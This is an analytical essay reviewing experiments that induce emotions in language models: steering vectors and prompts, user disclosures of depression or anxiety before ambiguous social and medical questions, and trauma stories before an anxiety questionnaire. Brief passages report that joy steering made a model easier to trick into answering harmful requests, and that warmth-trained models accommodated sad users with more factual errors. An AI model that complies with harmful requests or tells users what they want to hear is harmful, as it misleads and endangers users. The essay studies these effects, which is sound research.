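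The column also pools the open-ended self-reports, the invented memories and the ambiguous scenarios. If each task had equal weight, a model that always reported the right emotion about itself but succeeded on only 62% of the memories and scenarios would average about 75%. Banayeeanzade and colleagues do not report separate success rates for ambiguous scenarios, word recall or sadness, so the results do not show how often an instruction to be sad led to sad interpretations, though the appendices contain examples of sad answers.

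### What the sad answers look like

With a sadness vector in layers 16 and 17, the model wrote that it sobbed in response to the late-night text message, which came while it was trying to cry itself to sleep after a terrible day. With a joy vector, it wrote that it was laughing and dancing around its living room with friends.

These answers would count as successes, but neither specifies who sent the message or whether it is bad news. A person with a negative interpretation bias might expect the message to report an accident, but these answers only add a sad narrator and leave the message just as ambiguous. The AST-D's raters had to decide whether an imagined outcome was negative, whereas PsySET's judge only has to decide which emotion an answer expresses, so an answer passes even if its narrator is sad for an unrelated reason.

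Another scenario, in which a dog runs towards you with no owner in sight, comes closer to testing interpretation. The fearful model's response mentions sharp teeth, the joyful model's predicts a cuddle, and the sad model's describes a lost, shaking dog that needs comfort. But the unsteered model's response includes a worry that the dog might attack, so the sad model's interpretation is in one way less negative than the unsteered model's.

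The example with Carlos and Dana shows what happens as the vector gets stronger.

| Strength (β) | How Carlos feels when Dana whispers |
|---|---|
| No steering | Curious and slightly concerned |
| 2.0 | Uneasy, and wondering whether the others are leaving him out |
| 3.5 | Sad and lonely, because he has felt isolated lately |
| 5.0 | Sad and lonely, in a sentence that breaks off into "I'm all alone" |

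The answer at 2.0 looks most like an interpretation bias, because Carlos takes the whispering to mean that he is being excluded. But a judge could easily label it as fear, and it would then count as a failure to produce sadness. The answer at 5.0, the main setting in the results, is clearly sad but includes less about the whispering.

Increasing the vector's strength does not always make the answer sadder. When the scenario was waking up and noticing how you feel, the unsteered model described feeling stiff and groggy. With the sadness vector at a strength of 2.0, it described being glad to be awake and pleased with its sore muscles. It described sobbing only at 3.5. The experimenters chose these examples as demonstrations, so they show what the score can count as a success, not how often each kind of answer occurs.

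### The judge and the human check

GPT-4o received each question with its free-text answer and chose one of nine labels for the answer. In one appendix, Banayeeanzade and colleagues name the smaller GPT-4o-mini instead. For the additional experiments in the appendices, they used a cheaper open model, gpt-oss-20B, which gave similar emotion labels but different scores for text quality.

To check the automatic labels, five of the experimenters each rated 200 pairs of answers, choosing which answer expressed the target emotion more strongly and which was more fluent. They ranked the methods in much the same order as GPT-4o did, with the five-statement instruction first, but by smaller margins. Their agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

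This supports the ranking of the methods, but not the success rates. The raters knew the target emotion and compared two steered answers, while GPT-4o had to pick an emotion from a list for a single answer. The raters also did not judge whether the model interpreted the scenario negatively, so an answer that expressed sadness for no reason would have beaten one that calmly concluded that the text message brought bad news.

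People outside the project can recognise the emotions that vectors add to a model's text. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), the target emotion had a large effect on how sad readers found the text, with a partial eta squared of 0.40. This is the share of variation that a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by other factors. There were about 190 readers, judging from the degrees of freedom. The strength of the vector had its largest effect on how comprehensible the text was (0.49).

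Text can also seem to express an emotion because the model's output has become incoherent. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who did not know the steering direction agreed that a vector between joy and anger changed the tone as intended. But steering towards anger produced incoherent text full of garbled swearing, which an emotion judge would probably label as anger. Llama-3.1-8B's highest success rate in free text, 92.4%, came from answers that scored only 1.7 out of 5 for coherence, so some of them may have been counted as successes for a similar reason.

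### Feeling sad or acting sad

A model told to pretend that it is sad may give sad answers only because it is following the instruction, which is a demand effect. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) criticises several recent experiments on emotion in language models, partly for not adequately separating pleasant and unpleasant states from role-play.

In the multiple-choice question, both the instruction and the list of answers name the emotion. Llama-3.1-8B chose the matching word every time, even when it was instructed to pretend it was experiencing "very little" of the emotion. Someone who feels very little anger would probably pick "neutral". The model seems to have complied by matching the word in the instruction to the word in the list, so its perfect score is weak evidence that the manipulation worked.

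The other methods make the model sound emotional without instructing it to feel anything. In free text, further training succeeded 73.5% of the time, about as often as the plain instruction. However, the model learned from its training data to turn ordinary sentences into emotional ones, and an ambiguous scenario is an ordinary sentence. We would expect this result from a model that had learned a writing style.

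Vectors are weaker evidence than they appear, because the texts behind the most successful ones also contained instructions. The vectors that did best on the multiple-choice question came from Reddit comments that the experimenters had placed after the words "Pretend that you are a human experiencing fear right now" (or another emotion). Without those words, success fell from 98.6% to 5.7% on the multiple-choice question and from 73.2% to 45.5% in free text. Much of the vectors' effect may therefore have come from the instruction to pretend. The instruction is not enough by itself, because vectors from another dataset with a similar instruction also scored near zero on the multiple-choice question.

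The instruction with five statements is PsySET's closest equivalent to an induction text. Statements such as "You're sick of this nonsense" add emotional content, and the model's answers become more emotional than with the plain instruction. But the prompt also tells the model to express the statements, so the model could just be complying more because the request is more detailed. Testing this would require giving the model the same five statements with no instruction and comparing the results with those from five neutral statements.

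### Sounding angry while reporting nothing

Applying a vector to all layers produced the target emotion in 72.7% of free-text answers but only 1.7% of multiple-choice self-reports. The reported percentages are consistent with about 80 questions per run, so 1.7% would mean the model chose the target emotion once or twice per run.

The free-text score includes self-reports as well, so its difference from the multiple-choice result reflects two ways of asking as much as a gap between reporting and behaving. That difference therefore doesn't establish that the model behaved emotionally without being able to report it. The published free-text questions about feelings ask how the model would feel if it were human, while the multiple-choice question asks for its "current emotional state" and includes "neutral" as an option.

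One sample answer shows why the response format might matter. With an anger vector added to all layers, the model answered a hypothetical question by saying that it was a language model without emotions, but that if it could feel, "I'd be FURIOUS". A judge would label this answer as anger, but a model that gave the same disclaimer before choosing from a list of labels could plausibly choose "neutral".

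The scoring also misses shifts too small to change the model's most probable answer, because the experimenters always took that answer. Suppose a vector raises the probability of "sadness" from 5% to 30% and lowers that of "neutral" from 90% to 60% (invented figures). The model still answers "neutral" every time and scores zero.

A rating on a numerical scale can pick up such changes. *Don't Ask* (2026) added vectors for states such as wellbeing during everyday conversations and asked the models to rate those states. The ratings moved significantly in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. Vectors can therefore affect models' self-reports, and PsySET's 1.7% probably depends heavily on the vector and the question.

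The same Llama model reached 98.6% when the experimenters added a vector only to layers 16 and 17. That vector came from different texts (the Reddit comments with the instruction to pretend), so the choice of layers was not the only change. When the experimenters tested injection at many layers, layers 8 to 17 often worked for free text, but only layers 16 and 17 worked for the multiple-choice question.

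### Intensity words

If an instruction produced something like a mood, a stronger instruction should produce a stronger mood. Banayeeanzade and colleagues conclude that words such as "slightly" and "strongly" change the perceived tone of the answers but not the lexical loss. The appendix results support this conclusion for the plain instruction, but not for one alternative wording, which asks the model to "simulate the language and tone" of someone with the emotion and adds five statements.

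| Strength word | Plain instruction: free-text success | Plain instruction: lexical loss | Alternative wording: free-text success | Alternative wording: lexical loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Very little" | 59.6% | 0.60 | 24.4% | 0.58 |
| "Little" | 63.5% | 0.60 | 66.0% | 0.55 |
| None | 73.4% | 0.59 | 84.6% | 0.53 |
| "Intense" or "high" | 77.7% | 0.58 | 85.5% | 0.52 |
| "Very intense" or "very high" | 79.9% | 0.58 | 86.1% | 0.52 |

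(The plain instruction scores 73.4% here instead of 74.6% because gpt-oss-20B was the judge.)

With the plain instruction, free-text success rises by 20 points from the weakest wording to the strongest, while the lexical loss hardly changes. With the alternative wording, the loss falls from 0.58 to 0.52, and most of that drop comes between "very little" and no strength word. Since "very little anger" is close to an instruction not to be angry, the drop may reflect whether the emotion is present rather than how strong it is. Compared with using no strength word, "intense" and "very intense" barely change either measure.

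The success rate also treats a mildly sad answer and a devastated one the same if the judge labels both as sadness. A higher rate therefore means that more answers were recognisably sad, but not necessarily that the sadness was more intense.

Word association might explain why strength words affect the lexical loss much less than the five statements do. "Intense" contains no information about sadness or anger, but the statements are full of emotional language, which makes related words more probable without requiring the model to have a mood. In *The truth is no diaper* (2025), people and several models gave their first word associations for pleasant and unpleasant cues. Without any mood instruction, the models' associations with unpleasant cues were even more negative than people's.

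### The other three models

Banayeeanzade and colleagues repeated the experiments with a larger Llama model, Google's Gemma3-4B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The figures below are for instructions without strength words, and gpt-oss-20B judged all four models. For the vector, the figures are for the setting with the highest free-text success among those with fluency of about 3 or above. If no setting reached that fluency, they are for the one that came closest.

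| Model | Free-text success: plain instruction | With five statements | Lexical loss: plain, then with statements | Vector in all layers: free text, then multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.4% | 84.6% | 0.59, 0.50 | 72.9%, 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.6% | 86.5% | 0.61, 0.61 | 74.0%, 8.8% |
| Gemma3-4B | 75.2% | 93.7% | 0.47, 0.42 | 53.7%, 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.9% | 90.8% | 0.58, 0.54 | 61.5%, 2.5% |

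The five statements increased free-text success in all four models. The gap between free text and multiple choice also appeared in all four, so it is not specific to the small Llama model. Every model always chose the target emotion on the multiple-choice question after the plain instruction.

Results on the word tasks were less consistent. The five statements did not lower the lexical loss in the larger Llama model, which counts against the idea that emotional language in the prompt automatically leads to similar words. Strength words also mattered more in Gemma. Its loss was 0.56 when the plain instruction asked for "little" emotion and 0.47 without that word, a change as large as the one the five statements made in Llama-3.1-8B.

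Gemma had a high success rate in free text, but its coherence score, which includes how well an answer fits the question, fell from 4.4 without steering to 2.5 with the five statements. An answer that no longer fits a scenario is weak evidence of how the model interpreted it.

Instructions may not be the strongest method for every psychological trait. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) found that vectors worked better than prompts at changing personality in 11 of 14 models. Two of the three researchers had also worked on PsySET.

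### Choosing words from a list

People forget many of the words on a list before they are tested, so mood can affect which ones they recall. Because language models have such good memories, PsySET gives the model the list and the question together and tells it to "select 10 distinct words". The model therefore doesn't have to remember anything. If it chooses "solitary" over "cheery" after being told to be sad, it has chosen a word that suits its role.

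Putting a distracting task between the list and the question would not solve this if the list stayed in the context. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025), a model recognised every word it had studied, whether the test came immediately or after a set of maths problems. Its only mistakes were wrongly recognising 5% of new words in general and 11% of "lures", which are new words closely related to studied words.

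Those mistakes could make a better test of mood-congruent memory. If a sad text made a model wrongly recognise more unpleasant lures but not more pleasant ones, the model could not have copied those lures from the list. The experimenter would also need foils, here unpleasant words unrelated to anything on the list.

No published experiment seems to have given a language model a sad or anxious story, without telling it to feel anything, and then tested its recall of pleasant and unpleasant words. So the closest human comparison, the diaries in Onysk and Huys, has no direct counterpart in models. PsySET differs because it tells models which emotion to express, and it shows that they can choose words to match.

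The invented memories are even further from human recall. When asked for a past situation that caused strong feelings, the unsteered model described volunteering at an animal shelter, the joyful one described its wedding day, and the sad one described the death of its grandmother. A person in a sad mood selects from events that happened to them, whereas the model has no personal past and made up a story to fit the requested mood.

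### Effects on unrelated tasks

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tested whether the emotions affected unrelated tasks, such as correcting false claims, refusing harmful requests and avoiding stereotypes. Based on human research, they expected anger to increase prejudice. Anger had little effect on the measures of bias in Llama-3.1-8B, but joy made them worse. Joy also made it easier to trick the model into answering harmful requests. This is the opposite of what we would expect if unpleasant emotions generally made a model's judgments worse.

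Some of these changes may come from the scoring. Automatic graders had trouble with very emotional answers and sometimes marked a correct answer wrong because enthusiastic text obscured it. For example, when asked whether people from Berlin commit more crimes, the joyful model wrote so much about the joy of reunification that its rejection of the stereotype was hard to find.

One of these tasks gives a clearer example of negative interpretation than any of the printed answers to the text message. The model had to judge whether it was wrong for a roommate to open a juice box while the narrator slept in another room. Without steering, and when steered toward joy, the model found nothing wrong with this. When steered toward anger, it called opening someone's personal property without permission disrespectful. The scenario does not specify whose juice it was, so that answer relied on the least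 charitable assumption, that the juice was not the roommate's.

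## Distress attributed to the user before ambiguous social and medical judgments

PsySET's instructions tell a model which emotion to express. In everyday use, the emotion is more often the user's. Someone might mention feeling low before asking why a friend was curt with them. Fong and colleagues tested this situation with ambiguous social events. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues, 2026) tested a medical version, in which patients with a brain aneurysm say what they are afraid of and ask what to do.

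A user's distress, unlike a trauma narrative about a stranger, gives the model information about the person asking, so it could change the answer for several reasons.

### Four explanations for a changed answer

Suppose a user writes that they have been avoiding people lately, then asks why a colleague ended a call so quickly. The model might suggest that the colleague finds them cold. It could be inferring this from what the user wrote, because someone who avoids people can come across as cold.

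It could also be accommodation, meaning the model goes along with what the user seems to believe or want. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* gives the example of a patient who fears catching HIV from a door handle. A clinician would try to disprove the fear, whereas a model may list unlikely ways it could come true and add soothing words.

Empathy would change how the model talks to the user, but not necessarily what it concludes about the colleague. A mood-like bias would make the model interpret events more negatively, whoever they concern. The nearest human equivalent of such a bias is emotional contagion, in which one person catches another's feeling. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that empathy differs from contagion because the empathic person still knows the feeling is someone else's. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026)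 points out that a model can represent fear as belonging to the user, which is not the same as being afraid.

| Explanation | Expected effect on social interpretations | Expected effect on aneurysm advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | More explanations that involve the user's symptoms | More treatment if the patient fears rupture, perhaps less if they fear treatment |
| Accommodation | Kinder interpretations, if the user wants reassurance | The same as for inference |
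| Empathy in wording only | The same explanations with more sympathy | The same advice with more sympathy |
| Mood-like bias | More negative interpretations in general, including of how others see the user | A similar change after either fear |

Accommodation is the hardest of these to test, because a model could accommodate an anxious user by confirming the fear or by soothing it.

### Building 604 ambiguous events

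Fong and colleagues took everyday activities from an American time-use survey and social behaviours from two collections of dialogue. Three language models removed unsuitable entries, leaving 141 behaviours. The models then matched each behaviour with the five activities that suited it best, producing 705 scenario-behaviour pairs.

GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote a short first-person account of every pair. In one account, Alex hands the narrator two concert tickets, asks them to come along on Saturday, smiles briefly and goes back to his phone. The behaviour had to fit both a friendly and an unfriendly attitude towards the narrator. GLM-5.3-Flash then chose the better account for each pair or rejected both. It rejected both for 101 pairs, leaving 604 events.

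Each event appeared either alone or after a few sentences in which the narrator described three symptoms. The depression disclosures used symptoms from the PHQ-9, such as poor sleep and little enjoyment of usual activities. The social anxiety disclosures combined a fear, something the narrator avoided and a physical symptom such as blushing. The narrators never mentioned a diagnosis.

Eight models then answered four requests about each event, none of which added new evidence. The first was to list as many plausible explanations for the other person's behaviour as possible. In the second, the narrator said they kept replaying the interaction and asked what the model thought explained it. In the third, they asked again because they still felt unsettled, and in the fourth because they needed a clear answer before they could stop thinking about it.

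### What the percentages measure

GLM-5.3-Flash also coded the answers. It split each reply into separate explanations and labeled each one twice, once for its overall valence and once for its implications for the narrator. "She felt overwhelmed" is negative overall but neutral for the narrator, while "She resented you" is negative on both. "She was stressed but wanted to help you" also counts as negative overall, because under the coding rules any distress outweighs good intentions.

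The table shows the percentage of explanations labeled negative in replies to the first request. Phi-4's 22.18, for example, means that 22.18% of the explanations it gave narrators without a disclosure were negative overall, not that it considered a negative explanation 22% likely.

| Model | Overall: no disclosure | Overall: depression | Overall: social anxiety | Towards narrator: no disclosure | Towards narrator: depression | Towards narrator: social anxiety |
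|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.64 | 38.18 | 32.63 | 13.61 | 10.88 | 9.03 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33.35 | 40.44 | 34.75 | 7.54 | 5.86 | 5.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.72 | 39.23 | 32.43 | 7.49 | 7.21 | 7.17 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 31.99 | 36.78 | 30.55 | 9.33 | 7.55 | 6.17 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 32.36 | 39.06 | 35.97 | 10.41 | 11.38 | 11.58 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.29 | 37.98 | 32.45 | 7.70 | 8.08 | 8.64 |
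| Phi-4 | 22.18 | 31.77 | 26.95 | 4.94 | 4.38 | 4.51 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40.27 | 47.84 | 42.77 | 16.70 | 18.21 | 17.91 |
| All models pooled | 30.47 | 38.92 | 33.58 | 9.70 | 9.20 | 8.86 |

All eight models gave a larger share of negative explanations after a depression disclosure. The increase ranged from 3.5 percentage points in DeepSeek-V3.1 to 16.5 in Qwen3-8B. After a social anxiety disclosure, six models became more negative and two became less negative. The share of positive explanations hardly changed, so the extra negative explanations mostly replaced neutral ones.

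Explanations that reflected badly on the narrator became slightly less common overall. They fell in five models after both disclosures and rose by at most 1.5 points in the other three. Explanations favorable to the narrator became more common in seven of the eight models after a depression disclosure.

By contrast, people with depression or social anxiety favour negative interpretations of events that concern themselves. If the disclosures had given the models a similar bias, we would expect more explanations like "she resented you". Fong and colleagues suggest that distress makes unpleasant explanations more salient to the model but also prompts it to protect the narrator's self-image. This protective response could hide a mood-like bias, so the result is evidence against such a bias but does not rule it out.

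Ordinary sensitivity to context could also produce this pattern. If the narrator mentions poor sleep and low energy, "she was tired" may become a more probable explanation. The model might also infer that a friend had noticed the narrator's low mood and was worried. The coding rules would count that explanation as negative overall but positive towards the narrator. To check these possibilities, researchers would need to know how many explanations repeat or mention the narrator's symptoms, and Fong and colleagues do not report that number.

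### How certain are the differences?

Fong and colleagues report no error bars or significance tests. A rough, cautious check is to count each of a model's 604 replies per condition as one independent observation, even though each reply contains several explanations. The difference between two conditions has a 95% margin of error of about five points, or slightly more for the models with higher percentages. The increase after depression disclosures exceeds this margin in six models, but not in DeepSeek-V3.1 or Nemotron. The increase after social anxiety disclosures exceeds it only in Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. The percentage rose in all eight models after depression disclosures, which is further evidence of a real effect, although the models were all tested on the same events and scored by the same grader.

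The grader saw the disclosure along with each reply, so if text about depression makes language models judge things more negatively, it could have affected the grader as well as the models being graded. Two psychologists coded 40 replies per condition, and the grader agreed well with them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). But this figure combines all the conditions, so it could be high even if the grader was harsher after a disclosure. Coding valence again with the disclosures removed would show whether this happened.

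Some of the 8-point increase after depression disclosures could also come from giving any personal introduction at all. No narrator gave a neutral one, such as a description of redecorating the kitchen, so the results don't rule this out. Neutral passages had an effect of this kind in the stereotype experiment.

### Asking again

The next table shows the average percentage of negative explanations across the eight models, first overall and then towards the narrator.

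| The narrator's request | No disclosure | Depression | Social anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| List plausible explanations | 30.5, 9.7 | 38.9, 9.2 | 33.6, 8.8 |
| "I keep replaying this" | 25.0, 6.2 | 32.9, 5.0 | 25.6, 4.9 |
| "I still feel unsettled" | 35.6, 12.2 | 36.4, 6.5 | 28.0, 5.1 |
| "I need a clear answer" | 27.7, 6.5 | 32.2, 4.1 | 24.4, 3.3 |

The effect of the disclosures changed across requests, even though they stayed in the context throughout. At the third request, the gap between depression and no disclosure had fallen from about 8 points to 1. Judgments after a social anxiety disclosure had gone from 3 points more negative than those with no disclosure to nearly 8 points less negative, which a constant negative bias would not produce.

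Most of the change came from narrators who had not disclosed social anxiety symptoms. When they said they still felt unsettled, the share of explanations that reflected badly on them almost doubled, from 6.2% to 12.2%. The share barely changed for narrators who had disclosed symptoms. The models may have inferred that something probably went wrong in the interaction if a person with no known anxiety was still unsettled, whereas social anxiety would be enough to explain the feeling. They may instead have been reassuring anxious users, which would produce the same figures.

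These later comparisons have another problem, because a narrator who keeps replaying an interaction is already showing distress. Only the first request compares a distressed narrator with one who has expressed no distress.

Fong and colleagues also combine valence and confidence in one score. For each explanation, v is 1 if it is positive towards the narrator, −1 if negative and 0 if neutral. The weight c is 1/3 for a mere possibility, 2/3 for a preferred explanation and 1 for a confident conclusion:

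score of a reply = average of v × c over its explanations

A reply that "she probably wanted to help you, though she may have resented you" scores (2/3 − 1/3) / 2, or about 17%. The average score rose from 3.8% at the first request to 17.7% at the last without a disclosure, and from 5.2% to 23.4% with a disclosure of social anxiety. Part of the initial rise must come from the change of question, since a model expresses a preference more often when asked what it thinks than when asked for a list.

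The models' answers were also more certain and more positive towards the narrator when the final request followed the earlier ones than when they received it directly. Fong and colleagues suggest that the models may treat repeated questions as a sign of dissatisfaction with uncertainty. That would be accommodation, and it could occur without any disclosure.

### Why treating an aneurysm is a difficult choice

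A brain aneurysm is a bulge in an artery. About 3% of people have an unruptured one. A rupture is often fatal, but many aneurysms never rupture. Doctors can monitor the aneurysm, fill it with coils threaded through a blood vessel (coiling), or open the skull and close the aneurysm off with a clip (clipping).

López‐Grueiro Valcarce, Pulido Fraiz and colleagues, in *Management of unruptured intracranial aneurysms*, cite a rupture risk of 0.8% per year from European guidelines and a 4% risk of disabling complications from treatment. If the yearly risk stays constant, the chance of a rupture within n years is

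1 − 0.992ⁿ

which reaches about 4% after five years. Treatment therefore means accepting an immediate risk to avoid one that takes about five years to add up to the same percentage. That may suit a patient of 40 better than one of 85. But these are averages, a rupture and a complication are not equally bad, and the risk for a particular aneurysm depends on things like its size and location.

Experts have combined such factors into the Unruptured Intracranial Aneurysm Treatment Score, but it leaves many cases undecided. *Is the unruptured intracranial aneurysm treatment score (UIATS) sensitive enough* (Hernández-Durán, Mielke and colleagues, 2020) applied the score to 212 people whose aneurysms had already ruptured. The score favoured treatment for 52 and observation for 67, and was inconclusive for 93. *The natural history of untreated small (< 5 mm) intracranial aneurysms* (Rosi, Sekula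 and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on aneurysms under 5 mm as limited and sometimes conflicting.

A patient's fear is a legitimate factor in deciding whether to treat an unruptured aneurysm. The Unruptured Intracranial Aneurysm Treatment Score counts reduced quality of life from fear of rupture as a reason to treat, and *Psychological and cognitive outcomes in patients with unruptured intracranial aneurysms* notes that such fear can lower quality of life before any bleeding. In *Unruptured Intracranial Aneurysm Treatment Score Concordance for Unruptured Aneurysm Treatment*, Fonseca, Costa and colleagues (2026) write that the score leaves out anxiety. That is hard to reconcile with the item on fear of rupture, but they agree that anxiety influences doctors' decisions. A model that recommends treatment more often to someone who fears a rupture may therefore be doing what specialists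 do.

### How the recommendations moved

Narayan and colleagues used the records of 67 patients at their own Australian neurovascular service. They presented each case as a clinician's third-person summary, as the patient's neutral account, and as the same account ending with a fear of treatment or a fear of leaving the aneurysm untreated. Each model answered each version five times, and they took its most common recommendation as its answer. The specialists had recommended observation for 49 patients, coiling for 10 and clipping for 8.

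| Model | Version of the case | Observe | Coil | Clip | No commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Third person | 38 | 12 | 17 | 0 |
| | Patient, neutral | 38 | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| | Patient, fears treatment | 37 | 22 | 7 | 1 |
| | Patient, fears rupture | 35 | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Third person | 44 | 14 | 9 | 0 |
| | Patient, neutral | 39 | 19 | 5 | 4 |
| | Patient, fears treatment | 39 | 13 | 2 | 13 |
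| | Patient, fears rupture | 41 | 16 | 3 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Third person | 35 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| | Patient, neutral | 42 | 16 | 5 | 4 |
| | Patient, fears treatment | 42 | 21 | 3 | 1 |
| | Patient, fears rupture | 41 | 17 | 3 | 6 |

Some of the largest changes occurred when the patient described the case instead of a clinician, even with no mention of fear. Gemini's clipping recommendations fell from 17 to 5 and GPT-5.4's from 17 to 8. Comparing a frightened patient's account directly with the clinician's summary would have made these changes look like effects of fear.

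The narrator's perspective may also matter in social questions. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) found that models developed the user's interpretation in 13 of 36 replies to first-person accounts and 7 of 36 replies to third-person ones. This is only suggestive because there were few replies and a single coder.

Compared with the neutral patient account, fear of treatment moved Claude from recommending treatment to not committing itself in ten cases, and never the other way (p = 0.002). Fear of rupture also made Claude slightly more cautious, with three cases moving from treatment to no commitment, two from treatment to observation, and none moving back. Fear of rupture would favour treatment, so neither accommodation nor inference from the fear explains this shift well. Something like general anxiety in the model could make it more cautious after either fear, but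 so could training to be careful with distressed users.

When the patient feared a rupture, GPT-5.4 changed its recommendation from observation to coiling in three cases and from clipping to coiling in four. The change from observation to coiling could reflect either inference or accommodation, but a fear of rupture gives no obvious reason to prefer coiling to clipping. Gemini recommended treatment to slightly more patients who feared treatment (24) than patients who feared a rupture (20), the opposite of what we would expect if its recommendations simply accommodated patients' fears.

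Narayan and colleagues describe moves away from the specialists' decision as clinically harmful. When a sentence expressing either of two fears was added, they counted 10 changes to the specialists' choice and 18 to another option. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance almost one time in five. But when most recommendations already match the specialists' choice, random changes will usually move away from it. The specialists also judged the real cases, without the added sentence, so a different answer to the altered case is not necessarily worse.

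### How the wording moved

Narayan and colleagues used lists of words and phrases to compare the style of the answers to the two fears. They did not report the same measures for the neutral account, so the figures show how the answers to the two fears differ but not how adding a fear changes the answers.

| Measure (fear of treatment, then fear of rupture) | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro |
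|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that open with empathy | 0%, 0% | 48%, 28% | 40%, 85% |
| Answers that cite guidelines or literature | 38%, 56% | 48%, 66% | 38%, 70% |
| Recommendation in the first 50 characters | 55%, 52% | 10%, 10% | 30%, 5% |
| Hedging words per 100 words | 1.35, 1.03 | 1.68, 1.55 | 0.89, 0.73 |

When the patient feared a rupture, Gemini opened with empathy more than twice as often but recommended observation to almost the same number of patients. GPT-5.4 changed some of its recommendations but never opened with empathy. A sympathetic tone is therefore a poor indicator of whether the user's distress changed the model's judgment.

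Narayan and colleagues are most concerned that Gemini combined empathy with confidence when patients feared a rupture. But its answers contained 1.15 confidence markers per 100 words in those cases, compared with 1.00 when patients feared treatment, a difference of about a third of a marker in an answer of average length.

The empathy may depend on whether the advice is welcome. All three models usually recommended observation, which would be welcome to a patient afraid of surgery but not to one afraid of a rupture. A model might therefore offer more sympathy and cite more guidelines when its recommendation is unwelcome. Claude's openings do not fit this explanation, because they were less often empathetic when the patient feared a rupture. Comparing the wording separately for welcome and unwelcome recommendations would test this explanation.

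### Separating the user's distress from the model's interpretation

Neither experiment can fully separate the four explanations. The social experiment cannot distinguish inference from reassurance, and in the medical experiment the patient's fear is itself a reason to change the answer. Gemini and GPT-5.4 show little sign of a general anxious bias, because the two fears did not move their recommendations in a consistent direction. But a narrower bias, in which fear of a rupture makes the rupture seem more likely, would produce the same change as accommodation.

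Questions with a known answer avoid part of this problem, because a user's sadness is not evidence about the capital of France. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to answer more warmly and tested them on factual and medical questions. The warm models made more mistakes than the originals, by 6.8 percentage points when the user added nothing personal and by 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. Inference from the user's sadness cannot justify the extra mistakes, and accommodation explains them better than a general negative mood does, since anger did not significantly widen the gap. But these models had extra training in warmth, so the result shows that accommodation can happen without establishing that it caused the shifts in the social or medical experiment.

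An experimenter could separate adaptation to the user from a change in the model's own interpretation by attributing the same symptoms to someone else. The narrator would mention that a neighbour had been sleeping badly and feeling hopeless, then ask about Alex and the concert tickets. The neighbour's symptoms are not evidence about Alex, and the narrator does not need comforting. If the model's interpretations were still as negative as they are after the narrator's own disclosure, word association or a mood-like bias would be a more likely cause than inference about the narrator or an attempt at reassurance.

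## Trauma narratives before an anxiety questionnaire and a shopping task

In the social and medical experiments, the distress was the user's own, a complication that traumatic stories about strangers avoid. Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 such stories, followed by an anxiety questionnaire. In some conditions, they added a relaxation exercise to see if it would bring the score back down. Later in 2025, Ben-Zion and a partly different team had AI agents buy groceries before and after traumatic stories.

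The questionnaire is a manipulation check, and the shopping task tests carry-over. Neither is an ambiguous item with a gloomy and a cheerful reading.

### The State-Trait Anxiety Inventory

The State-Trait Anxiety Inventory (STAI), like the questionnaire in the earlier anxiety inductions, has a state form and a trait form. Ben-Zion and colleagues used the 20-statement state form, which is better suited to detecting a temporary change.

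Respondents rate statements such as "I am tense" from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("very much so"). *Psychological Stress and Anxiety in Autoimmune Diseases* describes the standard scoring, which reverses the answers to pleasant statements, so a 4 for feeling calm counts as a 1. The total runs from 20 to 80, and a higher total means more anxiety.

Reverse scoring prevents a model that agrees with every statement from scoring as highly anxious. Half of the 20 state statements are pleasant, so answering "very much so" to all of them gives 10 × 4 + 10 × 1 = 50, as does answering "not at all" to all of them. A score near 80 requires accepting the unpleasant statements and rejecting the pleasant ones.

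Ben-Zion and colleagues call scores of 20 to 37 "no or low anxiety", 38 to 44 "moderate" and 45 to 80 "high". *A quasi-randomised pilot study on the efficacy and perceived usefulness*, a study of mindfulness sessions for socially anxious women, instead uses ranges of 20 to 39, 40 to 59 and 60 to 80. A score of 50 is therefore high on Ben-Zion and colleagues' cut-offs but moderate on the other set. Both sets describe people, so they don't establish what a given score means for a language model.

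### Five stories, one statement at a time

The stories were first-person accounts, each about 300 words long, of a car accident, an ambush, a natural disaster, an attack by a stranger and a military experience. The military story came from material for training psychologists and psychiatrists. GPT-4 drafted the variations, and two of the researchers edited them to match in style and length.

GPT-4 received each of the 20 STAI statements in a separate request, after a system instruction and the whole story, so its earlier answers were never in the context. This was sensible, because in a single conversation a model that had once answered "very much so" might have kept giving anxious answers merely for consistency with that answer.

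The experimenters set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero, so GPT-4 should give the same answer to the same request every time. But they also shuffled the order of the answer options, and the scores varied between runs. The ambush story, for example, produced totals from 61 to 71 in five runs.

With no story, GPT-4 averaged 30.8 over five runs, which counts as low anxiety in people. The table shows its scores after each story alone (the average of five runs) and after the story plus one of five relaxation exercises (a single run each).

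| Story | Story alone | Body | Chat-GPT | Generic | Sunset | Winter | Average after relaxation | Share of the rise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 61.6 | 37 | 34 | 34 | 47 | 49 | 40.2 | 69% |
| Attack by a stranger | 63.6 | 36 | 31 | 38 | 46 | 45 | 39.2 | 74% |
| Ambush | 65.0 | 37 | 37 | 38 | 44 | 53 | 41.8 | 68% |
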